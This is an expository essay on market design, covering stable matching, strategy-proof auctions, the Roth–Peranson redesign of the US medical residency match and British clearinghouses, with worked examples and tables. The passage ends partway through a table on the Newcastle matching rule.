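# The economist as engineer: market design in practice and the weight of incentive theorems

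## What market designers build and what an incentive theorem promises

In market design, economists write the rules by which a real market matches people or sells goods. Theorists had analysed auctions and matching since the early 1960s, but Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, dates the practical work from the 1990s, when economists designed auctions of radio spectrum licences and reformed the clearinghouse that places graduates of American medical schools in their first jobs. Economists have since designed systems that coordinate electricity generation, assign pupils to public schools, swap donated goods between food banks and sell Bank of England loans to financial institutions.

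Alvin Roth, the economist who led the redesign of the medical clearinghouse, described what this work demands in a lecture published as *The Economist as Engineer* (2002). A designer has to account for complications that a theorist could leave out to make a general point clearer, because people will use the market with those complications in place. Roth calls this a "responsibility for detail" and explains it by comparison with suspension bridges.

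In the simplest model of a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. The model is elegant and very general. Someone building a real bridge also needs to know about the metal, the soil and the sideways forces of wind and water. Engineers can't work out many of these complications on paper, so they study them with physical or computer models. They kept the simple model, learned how the complications interact with it, and over time built longer and stronger bridges on the same basic idea.

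Roth wanted the same for markets. He mainly argues that designers need laboratory experiments and computation alongside game theory, and he adds that they should publish what they did in enough detail for others to learn from it. The working conditions also resemble engineering more than theory. In the cases he describes, designers had only about a year to deliver a design after it was commissioned. They could borrow from the history of similar markets and sometimes adjust their own designs after launch. Part of the job was political, because somebody has to agree to adopt a design.

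### Mechanisms, truth and stability

In market design, the counterpart of the rigid-beam model is the theory of mechanisms. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, where money changes hands, into payments. In a clearinghouse for hospital jobs, the reports are ranked lists and the outcome is who works where. In an auction, the reports are bids, and the mechanism determines who gets the item and who pays what.

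Only the participants know their own preferences, so whoever runs the mechanism has to ask them, and they may have reasons to lie. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences, whatever those preferences are and whatever the others report. An incentive theorem proves that, under stated conditions, no participant gains by departing from a given strategy, which is usually to tell the truth.

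Such a mechanism is attractive for practical reasons. Li (2017) points out in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that its participants have an easy decision, no reason to spy on each other, and some protection against their own strategic mistakes.

A matching market also needs what economists call stability. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a short 1962 paper since reprinted (Gale and Shapley, 2013), introduced the idea using colleges and applicants who each rank the other side. If an applicant prefers another college to her own, and that college prefers her to someone it has admitted, the two can break the assignment and both be better off. A matching is stable if it contains no such pair and nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner. Instability is easy to discover, even in a big market. Roth notes that an applicant with an offer from her third choice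 needs only two phone calls to find out whether she is part of such a pair.

### Deferred acceptance, round by round

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in their model by giving a procedure that finds one, now called deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to employers in order of preference, and each employer holds the best applications it has received so far and rejects the rest. Employers don't accept anyone until the applications stop.

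This example has three students and three hospitals with one job each. The preferences below come from an example in Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007), with students and hospitals in place of his men and women.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lakeside | City | Mercy |
| Ben | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| Carla | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| City | Ana | Ben | Carla |
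| Lakeside | Carla | Ana | Ben |
| Mercy | Ana | Ben | Carla |

1. Ana applies to Lakeside, which holds her application. Ben and Carla both apply to City, which holds Ben and rejects Carla.
2. Carla applies to Lakeside. Lakeside prefers her to Ana, so it holds Carla and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to City. City prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
4. Ben applies to Lakeside, which prefers Carla and rejects him again.
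5. Ben applies to Mercy, which holds him. No applications remain, and every hospital hires the student it is holding.

So Ana goes to City, Carla to Lakeside and Ben to Mercy. (In a real clearinghouse, a computer carries out these steps using the submitted lists.) Ben has his last choice and would gladly move, but City and Lakeside each have a student they prefer to him. The same reasoning proves stability in general. If a student prefers another hospital to her own, she has already applied there, and the hospital has turned her down for a candidate it prefers. It replaces that candidate only with someone it likes even more, so it still wouldn't want her in place of the student it has.

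Stability can rule out trades that applicants want, though. Ana and Carla would both like to swap jobs, which would give each of them her first choice and leave Ben where he is. But City prefers Ben to Carla, and Ben prefers City to Mercy, so the swap would make the matching unstable. Gale and Shapley could guarantee only that, when applicants do the applying, each of them does at least as well as in any other stable matching.

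### Who can safely tell the truth

Ana didn't get Lakeside. Could she have got it by submitting a cleverer list?

An informal argument suggests that a student can't gain by misreporting her preferences, because hospitals don't consider when an application arrives. If her favourite rejects her, she is in as good a position at her second choice as if she had applied there first. If Ana lists only Lakeside, Carla still displaces her in round 2, and Ana ends up with no job.

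Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no other lie works either. He first shows that it is enough to consider lies that put the hospital a student hopes for at the top of her list. The main step then shows that if such a lie leaves her no worse off than the truth would have, it leaves no other student worse off. If Ana had a lie that got her City or something better, Carla would also do at least as well as before. The two of them would then fill City and Lakeside, and Ben would be at Mercy again. Ben prefers City to Mercy, so he must have applied to City and been rejected for someone City likes more. The only such person is Ana, so she is at City, where the truth would have put her. The full proof applies the same reasoning to a market of any size, working backwards from the last application.

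The hospitals in this example have nothing to gain from lying either, because with these particular lists the procedure gives the same matching when the hospitals make the offers. But Roth showed in the same 1982 paper that no mechanism can always produce a stable matching and also make truth-telling safe for everybody. His later survey has a version of the proof that needs only four participants.

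Suppose Dev prefers North hospital to South and Eve prefers South to North, while North would rather have Eve and South would rather have Dev. Two matchings are stable. One gives both students their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs. Any stable mechanism has to pick one. If it picks the students' favourite, North can claim it would sooner leave the job empty than hire Dev. The only stable matching then sends Eve to North and Dev to South, so the mechanism has to produce it, and North gains by lying. If the mechanism picks the hospitals' favourite instead, Dev can gain in the same way by claiming he would never work at South.

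So a designer who insists on stability can make honesty a dominant strategy for only one side of the market, and only if the participants on that side each want a single partner. Hospitals usually hire several people, and Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, showed that no stable procedure makes honesty a dominant strategy for such participants, even when they make the offers.

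The alternative is to give up stability. The first student takes whichever hospital she likes, the second chooses from those that remain, and so on. Everyone can then safely tell the truth, including the hospitals, since their lists aren't used. No other matching would make some participants better off without making others worse off. But the result may be unstable. If a student and a hospital prefer each other to their assigned matches, they have every reason to make their own arrangement. Theorems of this kind help a designer by showing which combinations of properties are possible in the simple model, which saves the time of looking for one that doesn't exist.

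### Bidding the truth in an auction

The standard example of strategy-proofness with money is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 70 to you. The table shows what you gain or lose from each of three bids, first when the top rival bid is 60 and then when it is 80.

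| Your bid | Top rival bid is 60 | Top rival bid is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Lose: 0 | Lose: 0 |
| 70 (the truth) | Win, pay 60: gain 10 | Lose: 0 |
| 90 | Win, pay 60: gain 10 | Win, pay 80: lose 10 |

Your bid determines whether you win, but someone else's bid sets the price. If the item is worth 70 to you, bidding less can only make you miss purchases you would have been glad of, and bidding more can only add purchases you will regret. So 70 is never worse than any other bid, whatever your rivals do. Vickrey thought the format would spare bidders a good deal of "mental strain", because they could concentrate on working out what the item was worth to them.

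In a clock auction, the price rises step by step, and each bidder says only whether to stay in. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a sealed bid, so in standard game theory the clock auction is equivalent to a second-price sealed-bid auction. Many economists still felt that the clock was simpler for real bidders, and Li found a definition that distinguishes the two formats.

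He calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if each participant has a strategy that meets the following condition. At any point where the strategy and an alternative first call for different actions, the worst outcome that can follow from sticking to the strategy must be at least as good as the best that can follow from departing.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. Suppose the item is worth 70 to you, and you plan to quit when the price reaches 70. If you quit at 50 instead, you get 0 for certain, and the worst you can get by staying is also 0. Once the price is above 70, quitting still gives you 0, and staying can't give you anything better.

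The sealed-bid version fails because the best outcome of bidding 80, a win at a price close to zero when the rivals bid almost nothing, is better than the worst outcome of bidding 70, which is losing. To see that 70 is nevertheless the right bid, you have to go through the cases and notice that whenever the rivals bid very low, 70 would have won at the same low price. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person can recognise as best without reasoning case by case. Someone who can't reason that way can't tell a second-price auction from one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, where bidding above your value can be profitable.

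Deferred acceptance doesn't pass the test in general. Li cites Ashlagi and Gonczarowski's result that, for some school priorities, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce the deferred-acceptance outcome. Students can safely rank schools truthfully, but they may have to trust someone else's assurance that it is safe.

### Five conditions

All of these proofs are correct, but they are about models, and the models' conditions are easy to forget once someone calls a mechanism strategy-proof. Five of these conditions matter most.

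1. Participants can act only through the permitted reports. A student submits a list, a bidder names a price, and that is all they can do. Li says as much in a footnote: his model leaves out the possibility that one bidder throws a brick through another's window after the auction. When moves like that are available, participants often have no dominant strategy at all. A hospital that hires its favourite student before the match opens is a more ordinary case.

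2. Preferences have the assumed form. In the matching model a student cares only about her own job. A couple looking for two jobs in the same city don't fit, because for them the jobs are complements, worth more together than separately. The auction argument likewise needs a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her and wouldn't revise the figure on learning what her rivals know.

3. The rules are run as written. A dishonest seller who reads your sealed bid of 70 could invent a rival bid of 69 and charge you that instead of 60. If you expect this, you should bid less than 70. Here the clock has a second advantage. Li shows that an organiser can carry out obviously strategy-proof rules using only promises that each participant can check from their own dealings with the organiser. A seller can still plant a fake rival in a clock auction, and you may pay more as a result, but staying in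 until 70 remains your best plan. The description of the rules matters too. Li mentions that Google's advertising material for one of its auction formats appeared to imply that the format was strategy-proof, when it wasn't.

4. Nothing outside the mechanism changes the payoffs. Go back to Ben, who ended up at Mercy. Had he listed Mercy first, he would still have gone to Mercy, but Ana and Carla would each have got their first choice. The 1982 paper by Roth includes an example of exactly this, in which a participant who can't help himself by lying helps two others at no cost to himself. Inside the model Ben has no reason to bother. If Ana offers him a hundred dollars, he has one.

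5. Each participant decides separately and plays the recommended strategy. Strategy-proofness rules out gains from departing alone. Li proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also resist groups, in the sense that no group can depart and leave every member strictly better off, but this takes no account of money passing between the members. Suppose the two highest bidders value the item at 70 and 60 and nobody else will go above 20. If the bidder with the value of 60 agrees to stay out, the price falls from 60 to 20, and the two have 40 to share. As for playing the recommended strategy, a theorem identifies the best thing to do, and whether people do it is a separate matter. Your own safety doesn't depend on the others being truthful, but the quality of the outcome does. Deferred acceptance gives a matching that is stable for the lists people submitted, which may not be stable for what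 they actually want.

Gale and Shapley admitted that their work on admissions had entered a world of "mathematical make-believe", and claimed only that some of their ideas might be useful for parts of the problem. When Roth took on the medical clearinghouse in 1995, none of the theorems in his own book on matching applied to it directly, because they were all about simpler markets. He told Singh (2025), in *Alvin Roth On Matching Markets, Economic Engineering, & How Economics Has Changed*, that the counterexamples applied most directly. These showed that things could go wrong in a more complicated market, but the book didn't establish how often they go wrong or how much it matters when they do, which a designer also needs to know.

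This difficulty arises whenever someone wants to rely on an incentive theorem. In a deployed market, with its actual software, staff, participants and surroundings, some of the five conditions may hold, some may hold roughly, and some may fail outright. A proof that assumes all five may still be informative about that market, just as the rigid-beam model remained useful to engineers after they found that beams bend. But even a small breach of the conditions may do large damage to the conclusion, because these theorems put no limit on the damage. In his closing remarks, Roth divides the remaining work in two. Where the strategic environment gives participants more options than the model allows, he recommends computation for games that are too complex to solve by hand. Where participants may not behave as the simple maximisers of the theory, he recommends laboratory experiments.

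## Measuring how far a theorem holds in the real market: the medical residency match

An American medical graduate's first job is a residency, formerly called an internship. Residents do much of the work in hospitals, and in the 1940s hospitals competed for them by making offers earlier and earlier, until they were hiring students two years before graduation. Hospitals knew little that early about how a student would turn out, and students had seen too little clinical medicine to know which specialty they wanted. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and reference letters until a fixed date. That stopped the early offers, but it made the last days before the deadline chaotic. A student with an offer from one hospital and a place on the waiting list of a better one wanted to delay answering as long as possible, so the waiting lists hardly moved. People made rushed decisions,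 regretted them, and sometimes went back on them.

In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, modelled on regional ones in Philadelphia and Boston. Students and hospitals still arranged their own interviews, but then each submitted a ranked list, and a fixed procedure turned the lists into a matching. The organisers soon replaced their first procedure because of the incentives it created. Roth later showed that the replacement was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. Into the 1970s, hospitals filled more than 95 percent of their positions through the clearinghouse.

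Confidence in the match collapsed in the mid-1990s. Many students believed that the procedure favoured hospitals, and they discussed whether to submit strategic lists or avoid the match altogether. The American Medical Student Association and Public Citizen, Ralph Nader's consumer group, campaigned for a change. In the autumn of 1995 the match's board commissioned Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one. He worked with Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services, and *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the work in detail.

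Two theorems would have easily answered the students' complaint if their market had been simpler. In the market those theorems cover, when applicants make the offers, each gets the best job she could have in any stable matching, and none can gain by lying.

### Couples and linked jobs

In the simple model, each student wants one job and cares only about her own. By the 1990s the match had four features that broke this assumption or complicated it on the employers' side:

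- Couples wanted two jobs near each other, and submitted a joint list of pairs of positions.
- Some students applied for posts that begin in the second year after graduation. They also needed a first-year post, so they attached a supplementary list.
- Some residency programs had agreed to hand any unfilled places to another program, typically in the same hospital.
- A few programs wanted an even number of residents.

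In 1996, 1,008 of the 24,749 applicants were in couples, and 2,436 attached a supplementary list. Of the 3,830 programs, 282 had agreed to transfer unfilled places to other programs, and eight asked for an even or odd number of residents.

Couples had already caused trouble for the match. Before 1983, each couple had to name a "leading member", whom the match placed as if single. It then removed distant jobs from the other partner's list and placed that partner in the best remaining job it could. Suppose a couple's first choice is two particular jobs in Boston and their second choice is two in New York, but the match gives the leading member the Boston job and the other partner a bad one nearby. If the New York hospitals prefer the couple to the people the match has sent them, the couple and both hospitals can gain by ignoring the match. Roth attributes the failure to what he calls the fundamental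 law of marriage, "you can't be happier than your spouse". The match collected separate rankings from partners whose preferences were about pairs of jobs. Many couples made their own arrangements with hospitals, then returned when the match let them rank pairs.

With couples in the market, designers need a broader definition of stability. A couple and two hospitals can now break a matching together if the couple prefers that pair of jobs and both hospitals would take them. One hospital is enough if the other partner already has the job the couple wants. This definition still leaves awkward cases. Suppose a couple's first choice is for her to work at hospital 1 and him at hospital 2, and their second choice is for her to work at hospital 2 and him at hospital 3. Hospital 2 prefers her to him. If the couple gets its second choice, the usual definition counts the matching as stable, because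 hospital 2 wouldn't swap her for him. Yet if she withdrew, hospital 2 might take him. Roth notes in his lecture slides, *Redesign of the National Resident Matching Program*, that such a couple wouldn't like to learn that it got its second choice only because it had listed that choice.

### A market with no stable matching

Roth proved in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching. The slides give a small example, shown here with names added. Gita and Hal are a couple who will accept only one pair of jobs, Gita at Harbour hospital and Hal at Hill hospital. Each hospital has one place. Ivan is single and prefers Harbour to Hill. Harbour prefers Gita to Ivan, and Hill prefers Ivan to Hal. This leaves four possible matchings.

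| Who works where | Who can break the matching |
|---|---|
| Gita at Harbour, Hal at Hill, Ivan without a job | Ivan and Hill, which prefers him to Hal |
| Ivan at Harbour, the couple without jobs | The couple and both hospitals: Harbour prefers Gita to Ivan, and Hill has an empty place |
| Ivan at Hill, the couple without jobs | Ivan and Harbour, which has an empty place |
| Nobody has a job | Ivan and either hospital |

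Repairing these problems one at a time leads back to where it began. If the couple starts in their two jobs, Hill replaces Hal with Ivan, and Gita leaves Harbour because the couple won't accept one job without the other. Ivan then moves to Harbour, which he likes better. That leaves Hill empty, so the couple can apply again. Hill takes Hal back, and Harbour replaces Ivan with Gita.

Ordinary deferred acceptance works in one pass because a hospital only replaces a candidate with a better one, so it never regrets a rejection. With couples, a hospital can lose a candidate without getting a better one. When Hill drops Hal, Harbour also loses his partner, Gita, and it may already have rejected someone it would now want.

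Other basic theorems fail too. In the simple model, each side has a stable matching that all its members like best, and every stable matching leaves the same people without jobs. In 1996, Brian Aldershof and Olivia Carducci found a counterexample to both, with two couples and four hospitals that have one place each. It has exactly two stable matchings, and each couple gets its first choice in a different one. One of the two also leaves a student without a job and a hospital with an empty place. Applicants can no longer be sure that telling the truth is safe, even when they make the offers. The negative theorem still holds, so no procedure that always finds a stable matching when one exists can make honesty safe for everybody.

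Roth and Peranson had to run the match on preference lists from earlier years to find out how often such things would happen among 20,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom were in couples.

### Repairing instabilities as they appear

The designers did have evidence that stability was important. Regional clearinghouses in Britain that used stable procedures had survived, while most of those that used unstable ones had been abandoned. Laboratory experiments later supported the same conclusion. The designers therefore wanted an algorithm that favoured applicants as far as a stable matching allows and could handle all four complications.

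The old algorithm worked in three phases. It first ignored most of the complications and ran deferred acceptance, largely with hospitals making the offers. It then searched the result for instabilities and fixed them one by one. The new algorithm makes repairs all the way through. Its design comes from a 1990 theorem by Roth and John Vande Vate, who showed that in a simple market you can get from any matching to a stable one by satisfying one discontented pair at a time, provided you choose the pairs in a suitable order. In outline, it works like this:

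1. All positions start empty, and applicants enter one at a time.
2. A new applicant applies down her list until she reaches a program that has a vacancy or prefers her to someone it is holding. Anyone she displaces then applies down his own list, and so on.
3. A couple applies down its list of pairs, and may displace two people at once.
4. If a program drops one member of a couple, the other member has to give up a place as well. The program that loses this second person goes into a queue for checking.
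5. Once no displaced applicants are waiting, the algorithm takes a program from the queue. It looks for applicants who would rather be there and whom the program prefers to its weakest current match or to an empty place. These applicants start again from the top of their lists.
6. When both queues are empty, the next applicant enters. After the last one has entered, the algorithm deals with even numbers and handed-on places, and makes any further repairs these require.

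Suppose the algorithm is holding one couple, Gita at Harbour and Hal at Hill, and Ivan, whom Harbour rejected in favour of Gita, has gone to a third hospital. A second couple now enters, and one of them takes Hal's place at Hill. Gita then has to leave Harbour, and the algorithm adds Harbour to the queue of hospitals to check. When it checks Harbour, it finds that Ivan would rather be there and that Harbour would now take him. Ivan starts again from the top of his list and gets the job at Harbour, whereas a one-pass procedure would have left him at the third hospital.

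At the end of each round, nobody who has entered so far can break the matching, so the matching is stable once everybody has entered. But a round might never end, as would happen with Gita, Hal and Ivan on their own. The algorithm therefore logs people losing places in these ways and detects a loop when the same entries recur.

In a simple market, the order in which the algorithm processes applicants doesn't affect the result, but it can when couples apply together. The designers had no theorem to help them choose an order. Roth and Peranson tried six combinations of processing rules on the submitted lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995. In two-thirds of the runs everyone got the same job as in the baseline, and in most of the others only two applicants got a different one. The largest change was a chain involving 12 of more than 22,000 people. Roth estimates that the order typically affects about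 1 in 10,000 matches, with no sign that it favours any group.

The order in which applicants entered did affect how often the algorithm ran into loops. On the 1994 lists, it ran into 6 loops when couples and single applicants entered together in ascending order of code number, and 59 when couples entered first and the order was descending. It ran into none when couples entered last, provided programs went through their candidates from the top. Couples who enter last join a market in which most people already have tentative jobs. Since the order hardly changed who got which job, the designers chose the one that caused the fewest loops, with all single applicants entering before any couples. Randomising the order can help an algorithm escape some kinds of loop, but the designers decided against it so that anyone with the lists could reproduce the match exactly.

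The algorithm found a stable matching in every one of these runs.

### How many people the choice of algorithm affects

The students mainly wanted to know how much they were losing because hospitals made the offers. Roth and Peranson ran both the hospital-proposing and the applicant-proposing algorithms on the preference lists from five years of the match. They also estimated how many applicants could have gained by misreporting their preferences.

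| Applicants | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total submitting lists | 20,071 | 20,916 | 22,353 | 22,937 | 24,749 |
| Matched differently by the two algorithms | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Better off under the new one | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Worse off under the new one | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Could gain by misreporting, old algorithm (at most) | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
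| Could gain by misreporting, new algorithm (at most) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Between 14 and 21 applicants a year, or fewer than one in a thousand, would have got a different job, which was fewer than anyone had expected.

The table also includes failures of the kind the counterexamples had shown to be possible. In a simple market no applicant would be worse off under the new algorithm, but in each of three of these years eight or nine were. An applicant who gets a better second-year post may need a first-year post to go with it, and by taking one he moves someone else to a worse position, who then does the same to another applicant. Over the five years, two of more than 100,000 applicants had a job under one algorithm and none under the other. So the theorems do not strictly hold for this market, but they come close to describing it.

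After the results came out, many of those involved argued that the change would matter a great deal to the few applicants it affected and very little to the programs. A hospital may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth candidates, but an applicant has a clear preference between living in Seattle and living in Miami. The board adopted the new algorithm unanimously in May 1997. Many people had expected a bitter dispute, and Roth thinks the small numbers affected prevented one, since no group of programs stood to lose systematically.

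### Counting the people who could gain by lying

The bottom two rows of the table took more work because nobody can try every possible false list for 20,000 people. Roth and Peranson used the theory to narrow the search.

In the simple model where hospitals make the offers, an applicant who can gain by lying can always do so by leaving jobs off the bottom of her list. Dev did this in the previous section when he claimed that he would never work at South. The applicant turns down an offer she would really accept, and the hospital makes it to somebody else, who then frees a place elsewhere, and so on until a better offer reaches her. Only applicants who would get different jobs under the two procedures can gain by lying.

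To test whether looking only at shortened lists was also enough in the real market, Roth and Peranson first cut every applicant's list just below the job he or she had got. In a simple market this changes nothing, because deferred acceptance never uses that part of the list. In the real data it affected four people out of more than 60,000, so looking only at shortened lists seemed a reasonable approximation.

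Next, Roth and Peranson removed from each applicant's list the job the applicant had got and everything ranked below it. Under the old algorithm, 18,170 applicants had matched from their main lists in 1995. When all of them shortened their lists at once, 5,763 got a better job and the other 12,407 got nothing. Most of those who gained had benefited from somebody else's shortened list, so Roth and Peranson restored the full lists of the 12,407 and ran the match again with only the 5,763 shortening theirs. This time 2,907 gained. They repeated this until everyone still shortening a list gained, which took 14 rounds and left 16 people. Some of the 16 may still have owed their gain to the others, so 16 is an upper limit on the number who could have gained by shortening only their own list.

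In every year, the limit for the old algorithm is close to the number of applicants who do better under the new one, as the simple theory predicts. The theory predicts a limit of zero for the new algorithm, but in 1996 the limit was nine.

In theory, programs have more ways to manipulate the match, because they can both shorten their lists and understate how many places they have. Under the new algorithm, at most 18 to 36 of the more than 3,000 programs could have gained each year from a shorter list. Roth and Peranson refined the 1995 estimate from 36 to 22. At most 8 to 32 programs a year could have improved their remaining matches by reporting fewer places.

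All of this made it easy to advise applicants. Perhaps one in a thousand could gain by misreporting, nobody can tell whether she is that one, and an applicant who cuts her list one place too short ends up without a job. (Some applicants misreport anyway.)

### Were the old lists honest?

One objection was that the experiments treated the submitted lists as true preferences, even though students had been talking openly about gaming the match. If people had already exploited every opportunity to manipulate it, the lists would leave few others, and the set of stable matchings would look small whatever its real size.

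Dev and Eve's market from the previous section shows how this could happen. It has two stable matchings, but if North strikes Dev off its list, only the one the hospitals prefer remains. A researcher who ran both procedures on the submitted lists would get the same result from each, and might conclude that it made no difference which side proposed. But a new algorithm might lead people to submit quite different lists over time, and affect many more of them than the researcher would predict from the old lists.

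Real data couldn't show how many people had more than one stable match, because nobody knew the participants' real preferences. Roth and Peranson therefore generated artificial markets by computer, in which they knew everyone's preferences. These markets had *n* applicants and *n* employers with one place each, no couples, and random, uncorrelated preferences. All the simple theorems apply in such markets, so comparing the results of the two versions of deferred acceptance gives this number exactly.

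When every applicant ranks every employer, the set of stable matchings is very large. Once there are 1,000 applicants, more than 90 percent of them get different jobs depending on whether applicants or employers propose. But real applicants list only programs that have interviewed them, and most list fewer than 15. With lists of 15 and more than 10,000 applicants, the share drops below 0.1 percent, about the same as in the real match.

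There are also few stable matchings when programs largely agree on the best applicants and applicants largely agree on the best programs. Real preferences do overlap, so assuming uncorrelated ones made the test more demanding.

The thoracic surgery match provided a check using real data. It had 127 to 200 applicants in the years studied and none of the four complications, so the new software's handling of couples could not have affected the result. Switching algorithms changed the outcome for two applicants in 1992, two in 1993, and none in the other three years.

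I find this a convincing answer to the objection, though an indirect one.

The simulations show that honest lists would produce numbers like those in the data, so those numbers are no reason to suspect dishonest lists. They don't prove that any particular list was honest. They also take the interviews as given, so they don't cover what happens before the lists are submitted. For example, a program might hire a favourite early and then report one place fewer, which can slightly improve its remaining matches. The slides describe this as "a small cloud on the horizon". The estimate also changes one participant's list at a time and holds the others fixed, so it can't simply be applied to a skilled strategist who controls or coordinates several participants.

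### Why the numbers are small

In 1999 Roth and Peranson had found a pattern in their simulations but had no proof of it. Roth gave the proof to his class as an open problem in the spring of 2003, and two students, Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian, solved it. In the slides' version of their theorem, there are *n* men and *n* women. Each woman ranks all the men in any order, and each man has a random list of at most *k* women. The expected number of women with more than one possible stable husband is below a limit that depends on *k* but not on *n*, so the proportion of such women goes to zero if the market grows while the lists stay short.

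Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak extended this in 2009 to employers who hire several people. When workers make the offers, the proportion of employers that could gain by misreporting (their preferences, number of places, or both) goes to zero as the market grows.

Neither result explains why the match keeps finding stable matchings when couples are present. Kojima, Pathak and Roth showed that, under their conditions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches one as the number of hospitals grows, and so does the probability that the Roth–Peranson algorithm finds one. Their proof relies on the fact that when applicants' lists are short, many hospitals still have vacancies at the end, even if there are more applicants than jobs. If a couple displaces a single applicant, the resulting chain of displacements will therefore probably end at a vacancy before it reaches a couple.

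For example, suppose there is another hospital, Valley, with a spare place, and Ivan ranks it between Harbour and Hill. When Harbour replaces him with Gita, he goes to Valley and stays there. Hal keeps his job at Hill, and the market now has a stable matching. The real match had plenty of such vacancies. In 1996, programs left 3,547 places unfilled, although there were more applicants than places.

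The theorem requires that lists stay below a fixed length, that no hospital be too much more popular than another, and that the number of couples grow more slowly than the square root of the number of hospitals. In the match, people in couples made up 3.5 percent of applicants in 1987 and 4.1 percent in 1996. If couples remain a constant share of a growing market, their number grows too fast for the theorem to apply. The theorem also describes only the limit as the market grows, so it doesn't give the chance of failure in a market with 500 couples and 3,800 programs. The best evidence on that is still the fact that the match had found a stable matching every year since at least the mid-1970s.

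In *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (2017), Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno gave a different reason for the small numbers. They showed that in large random markets, even a slight imbalance between the two sides leaves almost everyone with only one possible stable partner, including when everyone ranks everyone on the other side. The artificial markets of 1999 had exactly as many applicants as jobs.

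Adding a third student, Finn, to Dev and Eve's market shows why. Finn prefers North to South. North ranks Eve first, then Finn, then Dev, and South ranks Dev first, then Eve, then Finn. When the students apply, Dev and Finn both start with North and Eve starts with South. North keeps Finn and rejects Dev, who then applies to South and displaces Eve. Eve applies to North and displaces Finn, and South turns Finn down. This leaves Eve at North and Dev at South, the same matching as when the hospitals make the offers. Finn ends up without a job, but his competition has eliminated the matching that Dev and Eve preferred.

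Both explanations fit the medical match, where applicants rank few programs and the numbers of applicants and positions are unequal. They have different implications for a match in which applicants could interview at and rank every program. If short lists are why the choice of algorithm now matters to so few people, it would then matter to almost everybody, as in the balanced markets that Roth and Peranson simulated. If the imbalance is the reason, it would still matter to very few.

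### Where the algorithm is in use

The match first used the new algorithm in March 1998. By 2002, according to Roth, it was placing more than 20,000 doctors a year in their first jobs, and about thirty medical specialties were using it to fill more senior posts. The slides, which cite work from as late as 2011, also list dental and pharmacy residencies, psychology internships in the United States and Canada, Canadian medical residencies, and trainee positions with law firms in Alberta. National Matching Services' *Research and Publications* describes the algorithm as used for matching around the world.

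Many of these markets are far smaller than the main match, so its figure of one in a thousand can't be assumed to hold for them. In Roth and Peranson's simulations of markets with about 100 positions and ten interviews per applicant, the choice of who proposes changed the result for about 2 percent of applicants, about twenty times the share in the main match.

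## Comparing designs in laboratory experiments

Roth and Peranson kept stability as a requirement throughout their redesign of the residency match, and much of the evidence for that requirement came from Britain. British hospitals ran into the same trouble about twenty years after American ones. By the late 1960s, consultants (senior hospital doctors) were promising posts to students a year and a half before graduation. A Royal Commission reported on the problem, and medical schools and their hospitals then set up more than a dozen regional clearinghouses on the American model. Nobody knew that the choice of algorithm mattered, so the regions devised different ones.

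### Seven British clearinghouses

In *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, Roth (1991) analysed the seven schemes for which he could get a precise description of the algorithm.

| Scheme | Type of rule | Always stable in the simple model? | Fate by 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (from 1969), Cardiff | Deferred acceptance | Yes | Still in use |
| Newcastle, Birmingham, Edinburgh (from 1967) | Priority matching | No | Abandoned |
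| Cambridge, London Hospital | Linear programming | No | Still in use |

The three abandoned schemes show that a clearinghouse alone isn't enough to stop early hiring. But regions differ in more than their algorithms. Newcastle's postgraduate dean, John Anderson, blamed a shortage of students. His region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, so consultants in outlying hospitals hurried to fill their posts by private arrangement.

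Cardiff counts against that explanation, because it also regularly had more posts than graduates, yet its stable scheme lasted. Edinburgh is even better evidence, because it replaced an unstable rule with a stable one after about two years, and the replacement survived. Still, one city's change of rule can't rule out every other cause, and the pattern has exceptions. Two unstable schemes survived in Britain, and some stable ones have failed elsewhere. Kagel and Roth mention in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000) that Vancouver law firms left a stable match in 1995 and American periodontists left one in 1997.

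Theory couldn't settle the matter either, because Roth and Xiaolin Xing had shown in 1994 that people may hire early even when the final match would be stable, and may wait even when it would be unstable. Whether they hire early depends partly on how much they lose by doing so.

### How the Newcastle rule goes wrong

Newcastle's algorithm multiplied the rankings that each possible pair of a student and a consultant had given each other. It then made matches in order, starting with the lowest product and breaking ties in the student's favour. A student and a consultant who ranked each other first had a product of 1, so they always matched.

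One market in Kagel and Roth's experiment shows what can happen to everyone else. It has six firms and six workers, but only four of the possible pairs matter here.

| Pair | Firm's ranking of the worker | Worker's ranking of the firm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 and Worker 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firm 2 and Worker 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Firm 2 and Worker 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Firm 4 and Worker 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

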